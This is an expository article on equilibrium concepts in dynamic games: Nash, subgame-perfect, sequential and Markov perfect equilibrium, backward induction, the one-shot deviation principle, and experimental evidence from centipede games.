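# Nash equilibrium and Markov perfect equilibrium in games played over many periods by many players

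## What are histories, strategies and equilibria in a game played over time?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people, firms or governments do. In a game played over time, these players act in turn or repeatedly, and early actions can change what they later know, what they can do and what they stand to gain. Fleets that fish the same stock every year play such a game, as do firms that reset their prices every month.

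An equilibrium of a game is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing plan alone. In a Nash equilibrium of a game played over time, this condition must hold at the start of the game. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, it must also hold after anything that could happen during play. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players' behaviour depends on the past only through the part that still affects payoffs.

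### A small game tree

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) introduces the subject with an entry game. A challenger decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent firm holds. If the challenger stays out, the game ends. If it enters, the incumbent either acquiesces or fights.

```
Challenger
├── Out                    0, 2
└── In → Incumbent
         ├── Acquiesce     1, 1
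         └── Fight        -1, 0
```

The first number in each pair is the challenger's payoff and the second is the incumbent's. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, so the challenger likes unopposed entry best and a fight least. (Osborne's own numbers for the challenger are higher by 1 throughout, which makes no difference to any comparison.)

A history is everything that has happened in the game before a given move, as far as the players can observe it. The entry game has five histories: the empty history at the start, Out, In, In followed by Acquiesce, and In followed by Fight. Out and the last two end the game, and payoffs are assigned to those three.

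Here the players move in turn, and the incumbent knows what the challenger did before choosing. Many economic models have different timing. In a multistage game with observed actions (Gitmez, 2017, *Recitation 6 Notes*), all players choose at the same time in each period and see all the choices before the next period begins. For example, a firm setting its price in month five knows every price from months one to four, but not its rivals' prices for month five.

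The difference matters even in a game this small. If the incumbent had to decide whether to fight at the same time as the challenger decided whether to enter, the payoffs could stay the same, but the incumbent could no longer reconsider after learning that the challenger had entered.

### Why a strategy covers histories that will not occur

A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action after every history at which that player has to move. In the entry game, the challenger has two strategies, In and Out. The incumbent also has two, Acquiesce and Fight, which give its action after the history In. The incumbent has a strategy even if the challenger stays out and the incumbent never moves.

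A strategy includes more than a plan in the everyday sense, because it specifies moves even after histories that the strategy itself prevents. If we add a move to the tree so that the challenger can either hold on or withdraw after a fight, the challenger has four strategies, because it has two choices at the start and two after the fight. One of these is "stay out, and withdraw after a fight", which specifies a move after a fight even though staying out prevents the fight. Osborne concedes that readers may find "strategy" the wrong word for this.

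But the extra detail is useful, because the challenger cannot judge whether to stay out without some view of what the incumbent would do after entry. The incumbent's choice depends on whether the challenger would then hold on or withdraw. What players would do at histories that never happen therefore helps explain why those histories never happen.

These unused parts of a strategy can be read in more than one way. Osborne suggests treating them as what a player would do after a mistake. For example, the challenger intends to stay out, but if it enters by mistake and meets a fight, it will withdraw. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, read them instead as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do. They point out that, in a game with more than two players, this second reading tacitly assumes that all the others hold the same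 belief about how a given player would act after abandoning its plan. The assumption is trivial with two players, since each has only one opponent. In a game with fifty players it is strong, because forty-nine players must agree about behaviour that nobody has seen.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available while the other players' strategies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, write *s\** for the profile, *s\**₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ,

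*u*ᵢ(*s\**) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s\**₋ᵢ).

The equilibrium condition rules out only gains that a player could make by changing strategy alone. Two players might still gain by changing together, but the theory assumes that they cannot sign binding agreements to do so.

We can find the equilibria of the entry game from a table that lists each player's strategies and the payoffs that each combination produces. Game theorists call this table the strategic form of the game.

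| Challenger's strategy | Incumbent: Acquiesce | Incumbent: Fight |
|---|---|---|
| In | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria. In the first, the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces. The challenger would get 0 instead of 1 by staying out, and the incumbent would get 0 instead of 1 by fighting. In the second, the challenger stays out and the incumbent's strategy is Fight. The challenger would get −1 instead of 0 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever its strategy, because it only acts if the challenger enters. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not require the incumbent's plan to fight to be credible.

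Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of a player's ordinary, or pure, strategies. Players then care about their average payoff. Suppose the incumbent fights entry with probability *p*. Entry gives the challenger −1 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 2*p*. The challenger cannot gain by entering when *p* is at least one half, so each such *p* gives a Nash equilibrium of the entry game in which the challenger stays out.

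Nash (1950) defined equilibrium for any number of players in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium point is a profile that counters itself. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such point if mixed strategies are allowed.

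*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a second proof that is easier to picture. Starting from any profile, it shifts each player's probabilities a little towards the pure strategies that would have done better than the player's current mixture. This adjustment is a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. At that profile no pure strategy would have done better, so it is an equilibrium. A finite game tree has a finite table, so Nash's existence theorem covers it as well. The theorem does not imply that the equilibrium is unique, or that all equilibria are equally good for a player. In the entry game, the incumbent gets 1 in one equilibrium and 2 in the others.

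### Paths and subgames

The equilibrium path consists of the histories that occur when all players follow their equilibrium strategies. If the challenger stays out because the incumbent would fight, the path consists of the start of the game and the history Out, while the history In is off the path.

A subgame is the game that remains after a history that all players know. The entry game has two subgames. One is the whole game, which remains after the empty history, and the other begins after In and consists of one decision by the incumbent. When players move simultaneously, a new subgame begins only between periods, after everyone has seen the latest actions. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, on the path or off it.

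### Adding up payoffs over time

A game has a finite horizon if there is an upper limit on how long it can last, and an infinite horizon if there is none. A game can have an infinite horizon even if no one expects to play forever. Osborne notes that an infinite horizon suits situations in which the participants have no particular final date in mind when they make decisions.

With no last period, a plain sum of payoffs may grow without limit, and then two plans can both be worth "infinity" even though one pays more in every period. The usual remedy is to give later payoffs less weight. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives to a payoff one period later. A stream of payoffs *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on then has the value

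*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …

A player who receives 2 in every period and has a discount factor of 0.9 values the stream at *V* = 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … From the second period onwards, the player faces the same stream one period later, so *V* = 2 + 0.9*V*, which gives *V* = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. In general, a constant payoff *x* is worth *x*/(1 − δ). Authors often multiply the total by 1 − δ, which turns 20 back into 2 and allows a direct comparison with the payoff from a single period.

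Discounting can represent impatience or the risk that the game stops. If the game ends with probability 0.1 after each period, a payoff three periods ahead arrives with probability 0.9³, so a player who does not otherwise discount payoffs values the stream exactly as above.

### Repeated games and trigger strategies

In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-period game, called the stage game, in every period and observe what everyone did in earlier periods. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, while defecting changes neither payoff.

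| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

Repetition lets players make their present choice depend on past ones. A trigger strategy cooperates until someone deviates and then switches to a punishment. In its harshest form here, the punishment is to defect forever. Suppose both players use it. As long as they keep to it, each gets 2 per period, worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once, but then faces an opponent who will never cooperate again, and can do no better than 0 from the next period on. The deviation does not pay if

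2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 3, so the two trigger strategies form a Nash equilibrium with cooperation in every period. The punishment is off the equilibrium path, so it never takes place. Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium, so repeating the game adds equilibria without removing the old one. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris describe it as a general lesson of the theory that the set of equilibria grows greatly when strategies punish players for past events that don't affect present payoffs.

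The number of possible plans also grows very fast. Each round of the two-player dilemma can end in four ways, so in a game of three rounds a player may have to move after 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories. With two actions to choose from after each history, the player has 2²¹, or about two million, pure strategies. If ten players each choose between two actions, there are more than a billion possible histories after three rounds.

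### Stochastic games

In a repeated game, the players face the same stage game in every period, whatever they did before. In a fishery, however, a large catch this year leaves fewer fish for the next. A stochastic game allows for such effects by adding a state, which is roughly a summary of whatever in the past still matters for actions and payoffs. In the n-player version that Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe, the players choose actions in each period, and these actions and the current state determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

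A small example comes from *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. In each period, two players face one of two prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in both, but it raises the other player's payoff by more in the first dilemma than in the second, say by 3 rather than 2. In one version of the game, the players face the first dilemma next period only if both cooperate now. Defecting therefore lowers the other player's current payoff and puts both players in the worse dilemma next period.

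Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version is narrower than the modern one. Takahashi (1962), in *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies*, describes it as a game in which two players move among a finite number of positions and one player's gain is always the other's loss. At each position, both players choose an action and one pays the other. The game then either stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that depend on the two actions. The chance of stopping is always positive, which keeps the expected total payment finite, as discounting does. If no single payment exceeds *M* and the chance of stopping is never below *s*, the expected total cannot exceed *M*/*s*.

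Shapley's players use stationary strategies, meaning that each time they reach a position they choose with the same probabilities, regardless of how or when they got there. Takahashi found that the value of the game, which is the amount that one player can secure and the other can stop them from exceeding, stays the same if the players may also use the rest of the history. Remembering more therefore doesn't help either player when there are two players with directly opposed interests. Memory does matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players gain from cooperation and the trigger strategy depends on memory.

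Later theorists extended the idea of behaviour that depends on the state to games with many players and partly shared interests. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that are relevant to payoffs. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

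Every Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse. In the entry game, Out together with Fight is a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ of at least 1/3, the two trigger strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium that is not Markov perfect.

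## Why can a Nash equilibrium rest on a threat nobody would carry out?

In one Nash equilibrium of the entry game, the challenger stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if the challenger enters. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would get 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting, so it would acquiesce. A challenger who foresees this expects 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. The plan to fight is a non-credible threat, meaning a threat that the player would not want to carry out when the time came.

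The Nash condition allows such threats because they don't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the challenger is certain to stay out. But if the challenger enters by mistake with some small probability ε, Fight gives the incumbent an expected payoff of 2(1 − ε), and Acquiesce gives ε more than Fight.

Subgame perfection rules out the threat without assuming that players make mistakes. In the subgame that begins after entry, the only Nash equilibrium is for the incumbent to acquiesce, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is In with Acquiesce. The mixed equilibria in which the incumbent fights with probability of at least one half are not subgame perfect for the same reason.

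A large loss from entry does not make the incumbent's threat of a price war more credible. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives a version in which the incumbent earns 300 as a monopolist, 50 if it shares the market and nothing in a price war. Sharing the market costs it 250, but once the challenger has entered, it still prefers 50 to nothing. Announcing the threat in advance does not help, because the challenger can work out that the incumbent would rather share the market.

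If the incumbent could sign an irrevocable order to fight before the challenger moved, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. Rasmusen recommends adding such a commitment to the game tree as a separate move. Accepting every Nash equilibrium instead would amount to assuming that all players can commit to everything.

A plaintiff can make a real commitment to go to trial by paying the lawyer in advance. Suppose the case is weak, with an expected award of 3. Filing costs the plaintiff 1, and a trial costs the plaintiff 5 more and the defendant 8 in legal fees. The plaintiff would drop the case before trial rather than pay 5 to win 3. The defendant knows this and refuses to settle, so the plaintiff never files. But if the plaintiff has already paid the lawyer a nonrefundable 5, going to trial costs nothing further and brings in 3. The defendant would then lose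 3 + 8 = 11 at trial, and so would pay up to 11 to avoid it. If the plaintiff can make a final offer to settle for 11, the plaintiff gains 11 − 6 = 5 after filing and legal costs.

### Five voters who all want the same thing

Non-credible threats are one way a Nash equilibrium can depend on poor choices off the equilibrium path. With many players, an outcome can also be an equilibrium because no player can change it alone.

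Suppose five people vote in turn between A and B, each seeing the earlier votes, and the option with at least three votes wins. Each voter gets 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Suppose also that every voter's strategy is to vote B whatever the earlier votes were. B then wins five to zero, and if one voter switched to A, B would still win four to one. No voter gains by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though all five prefer A.

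This equilibrium is not subgame perfect. If the first four votes split two and two, the fifth voter decides the result and gets 1 by voting A, but the strategy prescribes B. A wins in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. To prove this, call A *alive* if it needs no more votes than there are voters left. We show by induction on the number of voters left that A wins from every history at which it is alive.

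- **No voters left.** If A is alive, it needs no more votes, so it has won.
- **At least one voter left.** Suppose the claim holds with one voter fewer. If A already has three votes, it has won. Otherwise, a vote for A by the next voter reduces by one both the number of votes that A needs and the number of voters left, so A stays alive. By assumption A then wins, so the next voter can be sure of getting 1. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium this voter must get the best available payoff, which is 1, and that is possible only if A wins for certain.

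At the start A needs three votes and five people have yet to vote, so A is alive and wins. The same proof works for any odd number of voters. With five voters, the first two may still choose B, since the other three will then all choose A.

If all five vote at the same time, the result no longer holds. Nobody learns anything before voting, so the only subgame is the whole game, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including "everyone votes B". Excluding it requires a different argument, such as one that allows a small chance of mistakes. If each of the other four votes A by mistake with a small probability ε, they split two and two with probability 6ε²(1 − ε)². In that case a vote for A wins the election for A, and in every other case it doesn't change the outcome, so voting A is strictly better.

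### Backward induction and Selten's two papers

Backward induction is the standard way to find subgame-perfect equilibria in a finite game where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. We start with the last decisions and find the best action for the player making each one. We then replace each of those decisions with the payoffs from its best action, and repeat until we reach the start of the game. If a player is indifferent between two best actions, the procedure can produce more than one equilibrium.

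Reinhard Selten introduced the underlying requirement in a 1965 paper in German. The economist Henderson translates its title as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia" (an oligopoly is a market with few sellers). Selten called an equilibrium "perfect" if it prescribed equilibrium behaviour in every subgame, whether or not play reached that subgame.

Ten years later, Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, called that use of the word premature and renamed the older concept "subgame perfect". The new concept, perfect equilibrium, allows for small mistakes, or trembles. Every player chooses every available action with at least a tiny minimum probability, and a perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the simultaneous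 vote shows that a subgame perfect equilibrium need not be perfect. Selten also proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Backward induction starts from the last period, and a game with an infinite horizon has none. A player in such a game also has infinitely many alternative strategies, many of which differ from the equilibrium strategy after infinitely many histories. The one-shot deviation principle makes it manageable to check them. In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of one person's decisions over time. The principle also applies to games because each player faces a one-person problem once we hold the others' strategies fixed.

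A one-shot deviation changes a player's action after a single history and follows the original strategy everywhere else. Suppose that players observe all past actions, that their discount factor δ is below 1, and that each player's payoffs in any one period lie within a range of length *K*. Then:

*A profile of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by a one-shot deviation.*

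In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no deviation pays after any history, so no one-shot deviation does either. For the converse, suppose that no one-shot deviation from player *i*'s strategy *s* ever pays, but that after some history *h* another strategy *r* gives the player *g* > 0 more than *s*.

1. Let *r*′ follow *r* for the first *T* periods after *h* and *s* from then on. The payoffs from *r* and *r*′ can differ only after those *T* periods, so they differ by at most *K*(δᵀ + δᵀ⁺¹ + …) = *K*δᵀ/(1 − δ). Choose *T* large enough to make this less than *g*. Then *r*′ still does better than *s*.
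2. In the last of the *T* periods, *r*′ differs from *s* by at most one action after each history, because it follows *s* afterwards. By assumption no such deviation pays, so changing these actions back to those of *s* does not lower the payoff.
3. The resulting strategy differs from *s* in only *T* − 1 periods and still does better than *s*. Repeat step 2 for the period before, and so on. After *T* rounds the strategy that does better than *s* is *s* itself, which is impossible.

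Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves the principle for any finite number of players under a more general condition, continuity at infinity. This condition means that events far enough in the future hardly affect payoffs, and it holds whenever payoffs are bounded and discounted. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from −1 to 3 and δ = 0.9, everything after the first 36 periods can change a player's total by less than 1.

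Without such a condition, the principle can fail. Suppose one person chooses *a* or *b* in every period and gets 1 if they choose *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If they always choose *b*, changing a single choice doesn't help, but always choosing *a* would give them 1.

The principle makes the trigger strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma quick to check, because there are only two kinds of history to consider. If nobody has defected, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ 1/3, as before. If somebody has defected, both players defect from then on and get 0 in each period, while a player who deviates by cooperating once gets −1 in that period and 0 afterwards. So when δ ≥ 1/3, no one-shot deviation raises a player's payoff, and the strategies are subgame perfect.

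Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's last action, fails the same check. With δ = 0.9, a player who faces tit-for-tat gets 20 by always cooperating, about 11 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 3 by always defecting. No plan gets more than 20, so both players using tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium.

But suppose one of them defects once. If the other retaliates as planned, the two take turns defecting against each other, and the player who retaliates gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth about 11. Ignoring the defection restores cooperation and is worth 20, so the threat to retaliate is not credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, reaches the same conclusion for players who do not discount.

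### When players cannot see everything

If players have private information or cannot see some earlier moves, there may be no point after the start at which they all know the history of play. Rasmusen points out that the whole game is then often the only subgame, in which case subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria.

Suppose we change the entry game slightly so that the challenger can enter with either its own money or borrowed money, and the incumbent sees only that it has entered. In both cases, the incumbent still gets 0 from fighting and 1 from acquiescing, and the other payoffs are also unchanged. But the incumbent's decision no longer starts a subgame, because the incumbent does not know how the challenger financed its entry. Out with Fight is therefore now subgame perfect, even though the threat to fight is still not credible.

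David Kreps and Robert Wilson closed this gap in 1982 with sequential equilibrium. It applies to information sets, which are groups of histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where a belief assigns a probability to each history in an information set. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, reached or not, the player's strategy must be a best reply given the player's belief and the other players' strategies.
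- **Consistency.** The beliefs must be the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every action a positive probability and that approach the equilibrium strategies.

Out with Fight fails the first condition, because acquiescing is better for the incumbent whatever it believes about the money. Suppose instead that a challenger with borrowed money soon gives up in a fight, so that fighting it leaves the incumbent with 2. If the incumbent believes that the money is borrowed with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 2*q* from fighting and 1 from acquiescing, so the threat is credible if *q* is at least one half. Consistency permits such a belief, because the mistakes that lead to entry may involve borrowed money more than half the time. Whether a threat is credible can therefore depend on what players would believe after an event that never happens in equilibrium.

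Consistency also requires any two players with the same information to draw the same conclusion from a deviation, however many players there are, because all beliefs must come from the same sequence of strategies.

In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen conclude from their own result and an earlier one that sequential equilibria coincide with Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibria in generic games, meaning for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs.

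### Why assume rationality after an irrational move?

All of these concepts require players to act rationally at histories that rational players would never reach. This requirement is harder to defend in long games. If a player has done something the theory rules out, the others may have little reason to keep trusting the theory to predict what that player will do next.

In Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978, a chain store owns shops in 20 towns and faces a possible entrant in each, one town after another. Every encounter is the entry game with the payoffs used above. In the last town the chain store has no future to protect, so it acquiesces and the entrant comes in. In the 19th town, fighting cannot change what will happen in the 20th, so the chain store acquiesces there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every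 entrant comes in, the chain store never fights, and it earns 20 in total.

Most people expect the chain store to fight early on. If it fought the first three entrants and scared off the other 17, it would earn 34. Fighting would pay even if it took nine fights to deter the rest. "Always fight" together with "never enter" is also a Nash equilibrium, but it fails subgame perfection in the last town.

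If the chain store has fought nine challengers in a row, backward induction still implies that the tenth should enter and expect no resistance, although the same reasoning has been wrong nine times. Rasmusen considers incomplete information the most successful answer to this problem. If challengers think there is a small chance that the chain store prefers to fight, even one that would rather not fight has a reason to do so early, so that challengers remain unsure.

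The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, presents the same difficulty with two players and a growing amount of money. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) uses a version in which White and Black take turns either stopping the game or passing.

| Node | Player | White and Black get, if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | $4, $1 |
| 2 | Black | $2, $8 |
| 3 | White | $16, $4 |
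| 4 | Black | $8, $32 |
| 5 | White | $64, $16 |
| 6 | Black | $32, $128 |
| – | Both always pass | $256, $64 |

At node 6, Black gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so Black stops. White therefore stops at node 5 to get $64 instead of $32. The same reasoning applies at each earlier node, so White stops at node 1 and takes $4. Both players would earn many times as much if they passed for a while.

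Philip Reny argued in 1992 that this reasoning is self-defeating. At the start, both players may believe that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. If White passes at node 1, the players can no longer hold all of these beliefs. Black may then suspect that White will also pass at node 3. If so, Black should pass at node 2 in the hope of getting $32 at node 4. And if White expects Black to think this way, it was rational for White to pass at node 1 after all.

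Ken Binmore, who named the game in 1987 using a version with 100 nodes, also questioned how players should interpret departures from the theory. One answer is to treat each surprising move as a tremble, an isolated slip that doesn't help predict the next move. That is plausible after one pass, but 50 passes would require 50 independent slips. If each slip has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of all 50 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a habit of passing would be a much better explanation.

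Players may also read a surprising move as deliberate, which game theorists call forward induction. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) illustrates this with a game by Reny. The first player can end the game at once but lets it continue. Only one plan that begins this way is rational, so the second player can infer what the first intends to do next. The second player's best reply to that plan differs from the move that backward induction prescribes.

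Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. Common knowledge of rationality means that every player knows that all players are rational, every player knows that every player knows this, and so on without end. Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) point out in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* that rationality alone is not enough for this result.

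Aumann and Reny do not contradict each other. Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge of rationality. If White passes at node 1, that assumption has failed, and the theorem does not apply to Black's choice at node 2. Reny's argument is about that situation. Aumann also understood why people resist his conclusion, and wrote in 1992 that most would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it".

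The objection is much weaker in the one-period entry game, because the incumbent moves last and gets more by acquiescing, whatever it thinks of the challenger's reasoning. The fifth voter in a tied election is in the same position. The objection applies when players must predict the future moves of someone who has just behaved unexpectedly, so it gets stronger as games get longer.

### What people do in centipede games

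McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first experiment, with games of four and six nodes. Each session had 18 or 20 participants, who played up to ten times, each time against a different opponent. According to *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010), the experimenters made the rules, the number of games and the payments common knowledge. Only 37 of 662 games (about 6%) ended at the first node. In the first round nobody stopped there, and play most often ended at the third of four nodes or the fifth of six.

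Later work supports the general finding. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original experiment. In a systematic review, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) concluded that people often cooperate in this game, except under certain extreme conditions.

One possible explanation is that people are bad at backward induction, but two experiments with chess players gave conflicting evidence. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of their chess players stopped at the first node, including every Grandmaster. Levitt and colleagues followed the same design closely at two American tournaments, but only 3.9% of 102 pairs stopped at the first node, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so. Levitt and colleagues suggest that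 chess players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing on draws, but this should have applied to the earlier experiment as well, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

Levitt and colleagues tested backward induction separately with a "race to 100", in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57% of pairs, a player found this solution at the earliest opportunity. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the first player could win by starting with 1, but only 13% did so and then played correctly to the end. The fifteen people who made no mistakes in either version had ten chances to stop at the first node of the centipede game and never did.

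White also earned more by passing at node 1, an average of $44.85 compared with $4 for stopping. A selfish player who correctly predicted how this group would play would have passed too. But selfishness cannot explain all the passing, since 37% of those who reached node 6 passed there and gave up $64 for certain.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by assuming that players see a small chance of facing an altruist who always passes. Ordinary players then have a reason to pass early on, much as the chain store has a reason to fight to maintain doubt. Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey later tested a game in which the total stays at $3.20 and passing only makes the split less equal. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, report that 28% of first-round games with six nodes ended at the first node and 55% at the second. People therefore stop much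 earlier when passing creates no extra money. But the first node offered an equal split, so a preference for fairness would produce the same behaviour as backward induction.

Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games with different payoffs to separate such explanations. About 10% of participants stopped at the first node in most of the games. Altruism and fairness explained little of the other participants' behavior. Two other models explained most of it, each for different people. In one, players reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do. In the other, players make mistakes, but costly ones less often.

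There is less evidence on games with more players. Kawagoe and Takizawa describe an experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues in which three people took turns over nine nodes and all got nothing if everyone passed. When participants could earn thousands of dollars, they rarely passed. The experiment differed from the standard game in the number of players, the stakes and the final payoff, so it does not isolate the effect of the third player.

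The way experimenters ask for a strategy also affects how people play. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people play six-node games in three ways. Players chose node by node, filled in a choice for each of their three nodes in advance, or picked where they would first stop. The last method leaves out choices at nodes that a player's own plan would keep the game from reaching, which reduces eight possible strategies to four. Standard theory predicts that everyone stops at the first node under all three methods. People stopped later when they picked from the four shorter plans, while the other two methods gave significantly different results in only one of the six games.

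These experiments are often cited against subgame perfection, but they count equally against Nash equilibrium with selfish payoffs. In any Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, White stops at node 1. If play could end later, the player who moves just before the last possible ending would gain by stopping at that move. Play can end at another node only if at least one player has preferences other than these selfish payoffs, makes mistakes or misjudges what the other will do.

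## When do Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium give the same result?

In every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, play stops at the first node, but Black may still plan to pass at node 6 because play never gets that far. Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore give the same outcome but can differ in what the players plan to do at nodes that are never reached.

Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium can agree on strategies, on paths or only on payoffs. They agree on strategies if every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. They agree on paths if every Nash equilibrium path is also the path of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, perhaps one with different plans off the path. They agree on payoffs if they allow the same set of equilibrium payoffs. Agreement on strategies implies agreement on paths, which implies agreement on payoffs.

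In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium both lead the players to defect in every round, but the strategies can differ. If a Nash equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperates with positive probability. That player would gain 1 by defecting in that round, and by continuing to defect would still get at least the 0 that the original plan brings afterwards. But suppose there are two rounds, and both players plan to defect in the first and to cooperate in the second only if both cooperated in the first. Neither player can produce mutual cooperation in the first round by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because defecting in the second round always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating.

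Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium may give the same payoffs but different behaviour, because different patterns of play can produce the same average payoffs. In the repeated dilemma, both players average 1 per round if a coin flip decides each round whether both cooperate or both defect. They also average 1 if the coin flip decides which of them cooperates while the other defects. Rasmusen points out that most of the literature on repeated games defines outcomes as average payoffs, which do not distinguish between these two patterns.

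### When play can reach every history

*A Nash equilibrium that reaches every history with positive probability is subgame perfect.*

To prove this, suppose that a Nash equilibrium *s* reaches a history *h* in period *t* with probability π > 0. Suppose also that player *i* could gain *g* > 0 in the subgame after *h* by switching to another strategy *r*ᵢ. Let the player follow *r*ᵢ after *h* and *s*ᵢ everywhere else. This does not change the probability of reaching *h*, so at the start of the game the player expects to gain πδᵗ*g* > 0, which contradicts the assumption that *s* is a Nash equilibrium.

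The same argument works for any single history on the path of a Nash equilibrium, so subgame perfection can fail only off the path. It also explains why Selten's perfect equilibria are subgame perfect, because play can reach every history when every action has some chance of occurring by mistake.

If players make no mistakes, play can reach every history only if they randomise over all their actions, as they do in repeated matching pennies. In each round, two players show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. Each player can secure an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin every time, so both get exactly 0 in any Nash equilibrium. If one player favoured heads in the first round, the other could exploit this, toss fair coins afterwards and average more than 0. Both must therefore randomise evenly in the first round. All four results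 of that round are then possible, so the same reasoning applies after each of them and in every later round. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins in every round, and it is subgame perfect.

### Two players with opposed interests

Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Lecture Notes for 1st Year Ph.D. Game Theory* (2009) traces the theory of such games to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem implies that every finite game of this kind has a value *v*. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least *v*, and the second can keep the first player's average payoff from exceeding *v*.

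In a Nash equilibrium, the first player gets at least *v*, since otherwise they would do better by switching to the strategy that secures *v*. For the same reason, the second player loses at most *v*. The first player therefore gets *v* and the second gets −*v* in every Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so it gives the same payoffs.

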